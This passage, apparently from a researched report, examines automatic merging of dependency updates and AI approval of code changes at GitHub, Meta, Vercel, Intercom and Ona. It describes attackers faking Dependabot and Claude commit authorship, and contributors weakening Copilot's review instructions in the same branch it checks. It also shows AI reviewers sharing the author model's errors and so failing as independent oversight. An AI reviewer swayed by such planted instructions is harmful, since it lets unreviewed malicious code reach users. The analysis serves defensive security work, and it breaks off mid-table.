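Keeping a person in charge of that merge seems wise. Luo and colleagues gave coding agents 203 real upgrades that required changes to a project's code, and judged the results with tests that the agents could not see. The best combination, the model GPT-5.5 running in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 49.3% of them. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. A partial repair like this could still pass if the project has no tests for the missed files. Newer models may do better, but the team would still need tests that cover the whole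 upgrade.

### Why tests miss added behaviour

A project's tests can show that something has stopped working. But a thief who alters tidy-dates has good reason to keep it converting dates correctly, because errors would attract attention.

Even tests that run every line of a package can miss malicious code. If tidy-dates secretly sent dates of birth to an outside server, it would send the date used in the test too, but the test would still pass because the package returned the right answer. Hejderup and Gousios cite event-stream, an npm package in which a malicious maintainer hid code for stealing bitcoin wallets, as an example of the harm a bad update can do when tests miss it. More thorough tests of the package's normal functions might have missed that code too.

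To catch additions, a team has to test for things a package should never do. A date converter has no reason to contact the internet, so the theatre could block outside connections during its tests and investigate any attempt. That would catch some attacks, but the team could not list every forbidden action in advance, and harmful code may do nothing until it reaches the live website.

Uppdatera's method has an advantage here because it flags new code in any function the project can reach, whether or not the output changes. It would not detect code that runs only during package installation, because the project never calls that code.

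### The new code runs before the merge

Harmful code can act on the CI server as soon as the tests run it, or earlier if the package contains a script that runs during installation. A failed test keeps the harmful version out of the main branch but cannot undo what the code has already done.

A team that reads every pull request carefully still puts its CI server in danger if CI starts before anyone has read the change, so the danger does not come from auto-merge. The team can reduce the potential damage by keeping passwords and keys off the machine that runs the tests.

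The workflows in the Nais guide and the blog post have permission to change the repository, but they only read information about the pull request and never install the package, and the tests run in a separate workflow. If the theatre ran its tests inside the merging workflow, the new version of tidy-dates would run with permission to change the theatre's code. A cooldown can protect both the CI server and the main branch because it delays the pull request itself.

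### Trusting a bot by name

The merge rule treats a pull request as trustworthy because Dependabot opened it. But knowing that Dependabot changed the version number doesn't tell us who wrote the new code in tidy-dates, and Dependabot will propose a harmful version the same way it proposes a good one.

Attackers also impersonate bots. Git, the system that records commits, lets people enter any name as a commit's author, so the name is weak evidence of who made the commit. In July 2023, the security company Checkmarx found commits in hundreds of GitHub repositories that appeared to come from Dependabot. According to Checkmarx's *Surprise*, attackers had fabricated the commit messages. The commits sent the repositories' stored secrets to the attackers and altered JavaScript files to steal passwords that visitors typed into websites.

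Accounts of how the commits got in differ slightly. The Hacker News' *Password-Stealing Commits* (2023) reports that the attackers used stolen access tokens, which let a program act as the user who owns them. *Fake Dependabot commits*, in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, says that maintainers merged the commits, but also that the attackers stole tokens to push changes directly. An attacker who can push directly does not need a merge rule, so this case is not evidence that auto-merge failed. Using Dependabot's name probably helped the commits escape notice afterwards. Dependabot normally edits only lists of dependencies, so a Dependabot commit that rewrites a website's JavaScript should look wrong to anyone who opens it.

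The attacker behind IronWorm, a harmful program that spread through npm packages, used the same trick in 2026. SC Media reports that the security company JFrog traced the attack to one compromised GitHub account, which made 57 malicious commits in projects belonging to nine organisations. Some commits listed Dependabot, Renovate or GitHub's own automation as the author, and others listed Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The attacker also backdated several commits, some by years. GitHub's logs showed that the compromised account had pushed the commits credited to Claude.

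The Nais and blog workflows check the account that opened the pull request, which is harder to fake than the name on a commit. Some projects have used identity checks that could let an outsider's change pass as a bot's.

### The case for merging automatically

Supporters of auto-merge mostly argue that slow updating is the greater danger. *Manage dependencies with Dependabot* cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations to apply updates as soon as possible and ideally automatically. GOV.UK's developers also have a practical reason to merge automatically, because Dependabot stops opening pull requests when too many are already waiting (five by default). At GOV.UK, a low limit has contributed to incidents in which the backlog blocked security updates.

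Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, makes a similar argument about software that nobody is actively developing. Such software still needs security fixes, but it may have no one who regularly looks at its pull requests.

The figures from He and colleagues give this argument some support. Developers took an average of 1.8 days to merge the routine updates they accepted. Security updates took an average of 3.5 days in projects that had set up Dependabot's version updates and 8.2 days in projects that had not. The medians were all under a day, so most of the difference comes from a minority of very slow merges, which auto-merge could help most.

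Supporters of auto-merge do not recommend it for everyone. Thoughtworks wants a team to have security scanning and extensive tests, including tests of whole features and of performance. The team should trust these checks enough to immediately deploy any version that passes. For such a team, Thoughtworks would auto-merge even major updates to indirect dependencies, which GOV.UK's documentation does not recommend. GOV.UK also relies on tests and scanning, and suggests that Dependabot wait a few days before proposing a new version.

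He and colleagues would let projects with thorough automatic checks turn on auto-merge. They reject GitHub's view that each project should guard against malicious packages, because most developers lack the time and expertise to do so. They want package registries to vet new releases and remove harmful ones quickly.

Better tests make auto-merge safer against accidental breakage, but they do little against an attacker. Scanning helps if the scanner examines what the new code does. A scanner that only looks up versions in a list of known problems will miss a harmful version published an hour earlier. Registries could stop such a version by vetting it, but a project cannot make them do so.

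GOV.UK's doubts about human review are also fair. If the theatre's developers would have merged tidy-dates 2.3.1 without reading it, auto-merge removes very little scrutiny. But it also removes the hours or days the pull request would have waited for someone to merge it, when somebody elsewhere might have discovered the attack.

*Automatically merging dependabot PRs* reports that a faulty update soon merged because a test was missing. The post treats this as useful pressure to write better tests, not as a reason to give up auto-merge. That is a sensible response to an ordinary bug, because the team can return to the old version and add the test. But if the update had stolen the theatre's customer data, reverting it would not recover the data.

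## Letting a machine give the required approval

A team can require an approval as well as passing tests before a change merges. On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count a review by Copilot, its AI assistant, as a required approval. Meta, Vercel and Intercom had already built their own systems in which AI models approve code, and have published results.

### Whose approval counts on GitHub

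GitHub normally counts approvals from people who have permission to change the repository. Copilot could already comment on pull requests, but its reviews did not count. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment is only a comment until an administrator turns on Copilot approvals, which are off by default and still in public preview. Copilot's approval then counts toward the required approvals as a colleague's would.

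A large company can turn the feature off everywhere or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Administrators can also limit it to certain file paths, so the theatre could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its payment code. If anyone adds a commit after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, which stops a contributor from getting a harmless change approved and then adding a harmful one. This protection is optional when the approver is a person.

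On 27 August, five days before the change to approvals, GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. It also removed a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. With these features and auto-merge turned on, a program could open a pull request, Copilot could approve it, and GitHub could merge it without anyone reading it.

However, Copilot would add little to the theatre's check of tidy-dates 2.3.1. The update changes only package.json and the lockfile, and GitHub lists dependency files such as package.json among those Copilot does not review. If Copilot approved the pull request, it would do so without examining the version number or the code of tidy-dates. Its approval matters more in the tidy-dates repository, where it could replace approval by the maintainer, who would have read the contributor's four lines.

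GitHub still advises teams to add a human review, because Copilot can miss problems. Some organisations still leave approval to people. The UK's Ministry of Justice, for example, tells its developers that Copilot's comments do not replace the existing approval process.

### Approvals that involve no reading

Workflows like those that merge Dependabot's updates could give a required approval long before Copilot could, and they didn't need to examine the code. GitHub publishes a sample workflow that approves every Dependabot pull request. Renovate has an app whose only function is to approve Renovate's pull requests, so that a team can require reviews and still use auto-merge.

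A developer could use the same method to merge a change that nobody else had seen, by writing a workflow that approves their own pull request. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops workflows from giving approvals, but still allowed these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) rates allowing them as a high-severity weakness.

GitHub does not let an account approve its own pull request, but two accounts can belong to the same person or run the same AI model. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complains that one Cursor automation cannot approve another's work. According to the reply, this is because all the automations share one account. The user had already considered creating a separate app with permission to approve, which would give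 the reviewer a different name but would not make its judgement more independent.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a person asks Copilot to write a change, that person's approval of the pull request does not count, and another reviewer must approve it. CodeRabbit, another company's AI reviewer, is more permissive. By default, authors can tell it to approve their own pull requests, within any risk limits the team has set. A team can turn this off, and an author cannot turn it back on from the pull request's branch.

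Copilot's written instructions are easier for an author to influence. A repository can contain guidance for Copilot, such as which parts of the code need close scrutiny. GitHub says Copilot reads this guidance from the branch under review so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. A contributor could therefore weaken the instructions in the same pull request as the code Copilot is checking. A team that turns on Copilot approvals would be wise to exclude the instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve.

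### How Meta's RADAR selects changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of machine approval at a large company. It describes RADAR, a system that reviews changes to Meta's code and merges those that pass. Meta built RADAR because people could not keep up with the volume of new code. Changes per developer rose by 51% in one year, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. The changes that people merged roughly doubled in size, and reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within a day.

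RADAR first sorts changes by source. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, such as renaming a function wherever it appears. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people approve it once, and its changes then skip the AI review. A codemod that uses an AI model can produce different results each time, so RADAR checks each of its changes.

Other changes come from RACER, Meta's AI coding agent, which follows stored instructions called runbooks. One runbook might be for removing unused code and another for repairing broken tests. The remaining changes come from people, who may also have used AI.

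The next stage decides which changes are eligible. A runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in live services) in the previous 60 days. It must have enough merged changes to give a meaningful record, and people must have rejected or reverted few of its changes. RADAR also limits how many changes it merges from each runbook per day, allowing up to 2,000 for runbooks with good records. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code.

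A human author must have a suitable role and belong to a team that is on call for faults. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), and anything that needs additional review under Meta's rules.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. RADAR turns the estimate into a ranking, so a threshold called P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest estimated risk. Adams and colleagues give these usual thresholds:

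| Source of the change | Changes the risk score lets through | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | No risk threshold | No |
| Codemod that uses an AI model | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook with a good safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other RACER runbooks | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Human author | Safest 5% | Yes |

Organisations within Meta can choose their own thresholds. One organisation effectively skips the risk score for changes by bots and relies on the AI reviewer.

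The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as formatting, extra tests or the removal of unused code, and for dangers such as logic errors, exposed passwords and faulty login checks. It approves a change only if every part is safe and it rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. If it finds even one warning sign, it sends the change to a person.

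RADAR also applies deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input. For example, a change by a human author must have acceptable CI results, contain no forbidden phrases, and leave certain files untouched. The AI model cannot override these checks, so they limit the harm its mistakes can do.

Once a bot's change has passed, RADAR waits for a set time before merging it, and a person can still reject it during the wait. When a person wrote the change, RADAR can first allow them to merge it immediately and get a human review later. If the change then meets stricter conditions, nobody has to review it.

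### What Meta's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, with up to 25,000 reviews in a day. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. Their median time in review was 35% lower than with human reviewers. Adams and colleagues also report a fall of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. A fall of more than 100% is impossible, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

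RADAR accepts only changes that were unlikely to cause trouble, so its low incident rate does not show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores include 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 changes caused 100 incidents, the riskiest 1,000 would cause 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 would cause 40, a rate of about 0.4%. The safer group's rate would be less than a thirteenth of the riskier group's even if both received the same review.

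Most of RADAR's thresholds are far stricter than in this example, so sorting alone could produce an even larger gap. But many low-risk changes also remain outside RADAR, which would narrow the gap. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the fiftyfold difference comes from sorting and how much from the review. To find out, Meta could randomly send half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, and that the mix of changes may have shifted as the system expanded.

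The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because the denominator includes all the changes it reviewed, even the 204,000 or so that it did not merge. If none of those reached live services, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. That would still leave a large difference in incidents, but a much smaller one in reverts.

According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence that RADAR's approvals did no harm, although the experts already knew the outcomes. Meta also loosened one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports no decline in safety afterwards.

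RADAR's record therefore supports automatic approval of selected changes in a company that tests heavily, releases software gradually and can quickly undo a mistake. RADAR excludes open-source code, which limits what other projects can learn from it. Meta's engineers can remove a faulty change from the company's own website, but the maintainers of tidy-dates cannot remove a faulty version from the websites that have already installed it. Open-source maintainers also accept changes from strangers, whereas the human authors in Meta's study are known to the company.

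### Vercel's 671 merges without review

The web-hosting company Vercel tried machine approval on a smaller scale. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository that contains the company's marketing site, sign-up pages and customer dashboards and receives more than 400 pull requests a week.

Vercel uses Google's Gemini model to label each pull request as high or low risk from its title, description and changed lines. Changes to payments, logins, security or infrastructure should get the high-risk label and go to a person. Changes to styling, documentation and tests are usually low risk, and Vercel's system approves them automatically. The model must quote evidence from the code before it chooses a label. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that changes 100 or more files counts as high risk, and files with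 designated owners need a human review. Pull requests from first-time contributors never get automatic approval.

The model labelled 92% of security-related pull requests as high risk. The other 8% could have merged without review unless another rule stopped them. A successful attack could do more harm than Phamous and colleagues suggest. They say the worst result would be the approval of one low-risk pull request, but an attacker would be trying to make a dangerous change look low risk, and the harm would depend on what that change did.

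Vercel introduced the system in stages. For the first few weeks, the model labelled pull requests without affecting them, while engineers corrected its instructions. Vercel then made the labels and reasons visible to everyone before letting the model approve changes. The company planned to stop the trial if reverts rose above three times their usual rate of 1.7%.

In the trial, Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that were reviewed. Phamous and colleagues call the reviewed changes a control group, but engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. The engineers may have asked for help with the harder ones, which would make the unreviewed group look safer. The difference could also be due to chance. If two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 pull requests, both would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

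The absence of reverts is also weak evidence against rare harms. If each merge independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of seeing no harm in 671 merges is (1 − *p*)^671. For a harm that occurs once per 1,000 merges, this is 0.999^671, or about 0.51, so a trial of this size would miss such a harm about half the time.

| True rate of harm | Chance of seeing none in 671 merges |
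|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% |

The trial is good evidence against frequent failures. Vercel calculates an upper limit of 0.6% for the revert rate, or about one merge in 170. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 merges in a row without a revert. At its current pace of about 230 automatic merges a week, that would take three months. Reaching the same confidence for a rate below one in 10,000 would take about two and a half years.

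Even a much longer trial might not detect deliberate harm. Engineers revert a change when somebody notices a problem, and a change that copied customers' passwords might go unnoticed. An attacker would also design the change to get past the classifier, so the failure rate among ordinary changes would not predict the attacker's chance of success.

### Intercom's automatic approvals

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that AI agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases, and that more than 19% merge with no human reviewer.

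Several AI agents divide the review. For example, one checks whether the code matches its description, while others look for logical errors or safety problems. The system does not approve large changes, which encourages engineers to split them up. In a test on old pull requests, it flagged a change to one line of text on a page. Engineers thought this was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code.

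Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none. By the same calculation as for Vercel, if one in 1,000 changes caused harm, a pilot of 100 would have about a 90% chance of including no harmful changes. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, the system approved and released 497 changes written by Anthropic's Claude, but Intercom does not give a separate count of reverts for these.

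The company instead compares how often it reverted AI-written and human-written changes. For its servers' code, it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For the code that runs in customers' browsers, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. This roughly tenfold difference does not measure how well the AI reviewer works, because people reviewed some of the AI-written changes too. Engineers may also have given the agents smaller or easier tasks.

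Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its number of releases doubled. Machine approval therefore probably didn't cause a large rise in failures, but the company was changing much else about how it worked at the same time.

### The argument that human review was already empty

Supporters of machine approval say the human review it replaces is weaker than most people think. At Vercel, 52% of human approvals came with no comment, and 18% came within five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that "mandatory review was already theater". During the trial, Vercel had to undo one change that caused an incident. The AI model had labelled it high risk, but a human reviewer approved it.

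The argument has force, but a lack of comments is weak evidence that nobody read the code. A reviewer who reads a good change carefully may have nothing to add, and five minutes may be enough to check a new colour for a button. It matters more how often reviewers stop a change that would have caused trouble.

At Vercel, reviewers formally asked for changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. Phamous and colleagues treat this as a sign that engineers agreed with the model's labels, but it also shows that reviewers sometimes objected to changes the model had rated low-risk. If they had objected at the same rate to the 671 unreviewed changes, they would have held back about six. Vercel reverted none of the 671, so any faults in those six were probably minor or have not been found.

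Intercom argues that people had reviewed and approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. But when a company requires human review of every change, any outage caused by a change must involve an approved one. The outages show that review is imperfect, but not how many other outages it prevented.

The claim that people review more carefully when they have less to review has better support. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large, high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review, down from nearly 25. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%. The warning labels probably helped, because they showed reviewers why the model had rated a change as risky. But hasty approvals of high-risk changes fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

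Dependency updates are a poor fit for this kind of sorting. Ona, a company that sells coding agents, lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes to its own software. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) gives a dependency update as an example of a change to which the human reviewer often added only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Under Ona's policy, a low-risk change must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not alter database structures, data formats, infrastructure, login rules or monitoring. The theatre's update to tidy-dates would qualify because it changes only a few lines in two files, even though the new version of tidy-dates could contain anything.

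### Rules that still require a person

Revert and incident rates mostly measure accidents, but some approval rules are meant to stop one person, or someone using a stolen account, from changing software alone. A machine's approval serves that purpose only if the person making the change cannot control the machine.

On GitHub, a team can name code owners for particular files and require an owner's approval for any change to them. According to the documentation for Extra CODEOWNERS, an unfinished add-on, GitHub expects each owner to be a person or a team of people. A bot's approval does not satisfy the rule, even if it counts towards the ordinary number of approvals. If the theatre made a developer the owner of package.json and the lockfile, no dependency update could merge without that developer's approval. The routine updates that the theatre wanted to automate would also have to wait, and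 the developer could still approve them without reading them. Extra CODEOWNERS would let a team accept a chosen bot's approval for some files, but its developers warn against using it on real projects yet.

The two-person rule at the highest level of SLSA's standard for source code is stricter than GitHub's ordinary approval rule. Under SLSA's rule, one other trusted person has to review a change that a trusted person wrote, but two people have to review a change that a coding agent submits, and Copilot can't count as one of them. A repository that relied only on GitHub's rule could accept the agent's change on Copilot's approval alone.

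SLSA has become more lenient towards bots. Its early draft *Threats and mitigations* required two-person review of all changes, "even changes authored by robots", because an attacker might take over a bot's account. The current standard exempts trusted robots, such as Dependabot, only if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. Dependabot can meet that condition because GitHub controls the program, but the condition does not cover the packages Dependabot brings in. An AI reviewer that takes instructions from the branch it reviews would arguably be harder to trust, since the author of the change can influence its verdict.

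Audit standards leave companies more freedom. Many software companies get a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how they protect customers' data and control changes to their systems. Phamous and colleagues, one of whom is Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance, argue that under such standards a company has to show that it authorises, documents, tests and approves changes through a consistent process, but that the standards do not specifically require review by a colleague. They add that the AI model records a reason for every decision, whereas half of the human approvals were clicks with no reason given.

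Before expanding its system, Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the new process met SOC 2 and several other standards. Intercom labels and logs every AI approval, and the engineer who releases a change remains accountable for it. Meta was more cautious and kept code that affects its financial reporting out of RADAR. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither quotes an auditor's opinion.

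Companies without such arrangements may be unsure what an auditor will accept. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the compliance company Vanta's forum, a customer considering AI-only review asks how to stop Vanta's tests from flagging automated merges as failures, and whether anyone has got through a SOC 2 audit that way.

Auditors also care about who can change the rules. ISACA's *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* describes branch protection as a way to separate duties, so that the person who writes a change cannot also authorise it. It warns that companies often let engineers change the protection settings freely. With machine approval, an engineer could also bypass this separation by loosening the AI reviewer's instructions.

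At Ona, the head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the AI reviewer's instructions or criteria, and replacing the AI model counts as a policy change. To keep a person in the process for SOC 2, Ona lets the model approve a pull request but requires a person to merge it. After the system began, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the average developer went from merging 34 pull requests a month to 96. The person who merges a change is identified as responsible for it, but at that pace they are unlikely to read every change closely.

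## How well AI reviewers check code written by AI

Meta and Vercel judged their AI reviewers mainly by how rarely they had to undo changes the reviewers had approved. That measure does not show how many faults the reviewers missed. This matters more when an AI system also wrote the code, because the author and the reviewer may make the same mistakes.

### How common it is

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for traces that AI products leave, such as a vendor's account name or a standard line in a description. They identified 2,830,284 pull requests by coding agents and found an AI review on 248,641 (8.8%) of them. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that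 had both kinds of review.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found fewer than 100 pull requests both written and reviewed by AI in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third. Copilot did most of the reviews of its own pull requests, while other products reviewed nearly all of those by Anthropic's Claude Code. But a product can run several AI models, and different products can run the same one, so a review by a different product may still come from the model that wrote the code.

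Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found a much larger role for AI reviewers. They examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. AI agents were the only reviewers for 58.8% of the 12,975 pull requests that had a recorded review.

| Recorded reviewers | Pull requests | Share of those reviewed | Share of all |
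|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 58.8% | 22.7% |
| People only | 1,316 | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Both | 4,034 | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| None | 20,621 | – | 61.4% |

In one passage, Duma and colleagues give the share with both kinds of reviewer as 40.34%, which must be an error. Their table gives 31.09%, which matches 4,034 out of 12,975, and the three shares would add up to 109% if the 40.34% figure were right.

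The 8.8% is a share of all agent-written pull requests, while the 58.8% is a share of only those that were reviewed. AI agents reviewed 34.7% of all the agent-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied. This is still about four times the rate in the larger dataset, probably because popular projects are more likely to have an AI reviewer installed. The choice of projects clearly affects review rates. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with people's, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a review, against 39% in the full sample. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also missed any AI reviewer that left no recognisable trace, and their records for the end of 2025 were incomplete.

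A pull request with no recorded review may still have had a reader, because a maintainer can look through a change and merge it without commenting. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not collect human reviews, so people may also have checked many of the changes they counted.

In the repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones, so they do not seem to avoid agents' work. But 26% of their comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human ones. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much checking people do.

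Most of these AI reviews were probably comments rather than approvals. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,109 agent-written pull requests from before GitHub let Copilot's reviews count as approvals. When only bots reviewed a change, they always left comments and never formally approved it or requested changes.

### Merge rates and later fixes

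Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the outcomes of pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 reviewed only by bots and 68.37% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. They closed 34.88% of the bot-reviewed pull requests without merging them, compared with 21.60% of the human-reviewed ones.

The researchers then searched for keywords to find potentially useful comments on the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed. They counted a comment as useful if it raised an issue such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem. In 60.2% of the pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments were useful. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that poor comments contributed substantially to abandonment. However, they did not measure comments on merged pull requests or comments by human reviewers, so useful comments may be no more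 common there. GitHub's security scanner, which is not a general code reviewer, had the most pull requests of any bot in this group.

Merge rates are a poor measure of a reviewer. A reviewer who found every fault would cause some pull requests to be rejected, and a project where people comment is more likely to have someone available to merge. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection.

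Faults that appear after the merge are better evidence of what review lets through. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by agents for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later pull request to fix something the first had broken or got wrong. They estimated that the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people working in the same repositories over the same months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

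Both rates are low, but they include only faults that somebody noticed and fixed within a month. The study also does not separate changes that AI reviewed from those that people reviewed. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes, so a team that relies on AI review may have the same product writing, checking and repairing its code.

### Tests with known bugs

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured an AI reviewer directly by giving it changes known to contain a bug. They took 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed in 98 open-source repositories and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. A human reviewer had caught about half of them before the merge, and the others got past review and were found later. The AI reviewer received the repository as it stood at the time, without being told that there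 was a bug to find, and ranked its findings by severity.

The best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Copilot's command-line tool, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, and cost about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7% overall, so at this rate of progress figures for AI reviewers go out of date quickly.

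The six large models in the test opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their effort reading and searching, and seldom ran the code. Bugs were harder to find in large changes. Bugs that a reader could not see in the changed lines alone were also harder to find, and these were more common in two large company repositories that Yang and colleagues also tested, where results were up to 25.5% worse. Claims about the code in the text of a change can also sway AI reviewers.

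*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower results from a similar test of 174 bugs in Python projects. The best systems found about a third of the bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The gap between the two tests is probably mostly due to the older models used in this one. Both tests included OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini, and its best scores on bugs that had got past review were almost the same, at 33.4% in the first test, counting only its top five findings, and 33.7% in the second. Gemini Code Assist missed most of the known bugs even though 78% of its comments were useful, so a team should not judge a reviewer by how helpful its comments seem.

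Every change in these tests contained a bug, so the tests do not show whether a reviewer can tell good changes from bad ones. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review. If it listed as many for a harmless change, a team could not use the list to decide what to merge.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested that decision by showing models finished code, without naming its author, and asking them to accept or reject it. The models, which included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Cuadron and Gupta checked the verdicts against tests that the models could not see, and some of those tests may have covered details that are hard to judge by reading the code. But machine approval depends on this kind of verdict, so the 53% is a better guide to its reliability than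 the 71.9%.

All these studies used accidental faults, and AI reviewers would probably do worse against an attacker. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose testing this by planting vulnerabilities in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that run the same model as the code's author, a related model or an unrelated one.

### When the author and the reviewer err together

Suppose a coding agent rewrites the leap-year rule in tidy-dates so that every fourth year has a 29 February. The rule is wrong for 2100, which will not be a leap year. A reviewer who knows about the exception will object, but a second AI model that has learned the same simplified rule will approve the change, however carefully it reads the code.

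A second check catches fewer errors when the reviewer tends to misjudge the same changes the author gets wrong. Suppose the author gets 10% of changes wrong and the reviewer misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of changes (10% of 10%). If they always err on the same changes, both are wrong on 10%, and the review catches none of the author's errors.

Most real pairs will fall somewhere between. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each party errs with probability *p*, the probability that both err is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, this gives the following results for 1,000 changes:

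| Correlation | Faulty changes written | Faulty changes approved | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The reviewer is right about 90% of changes in every row, so its overall accuracy does not show whether it would stop 90 of the author's 100 faulty changes or none of them. For the same reason, a reviewer's score on bugs written by people may not carry over to code from its own model. Many of the bugs that Yang and colleagues used date from before coding agents existed.

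### How much models' errors overlap

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of 71 models, the average pair did so 60% of the time, while random guessing would have given 33%. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

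Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. A team that picks the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

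The questions were general-knowledge and academic, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The 60% is also not a value of *r* in the formula above, because it covers only cases where both models answered incorrectly.

Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming tasks, in which each task built on the code left by the last. The average model completed about half of the chains. If the models had failed independently, all ten would be expected to fail fewer than one of the 280 chains on the first attempt. Instead, all ten failed about 45 chains (16%) and all ten completed another 16%. The models may have failed in different ways, but some chains were harder than others, and that is enough to make failures correlate. Code that is difficult for its author to write correctly may also be difficult for any reviewer to judge.

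*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* measured the effect of having a second model review code. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running the code, and returned a final version. The table shows how many faulty drafts each reviewer repaired and how many correct ones it broke.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Correct before review | Correct after review |
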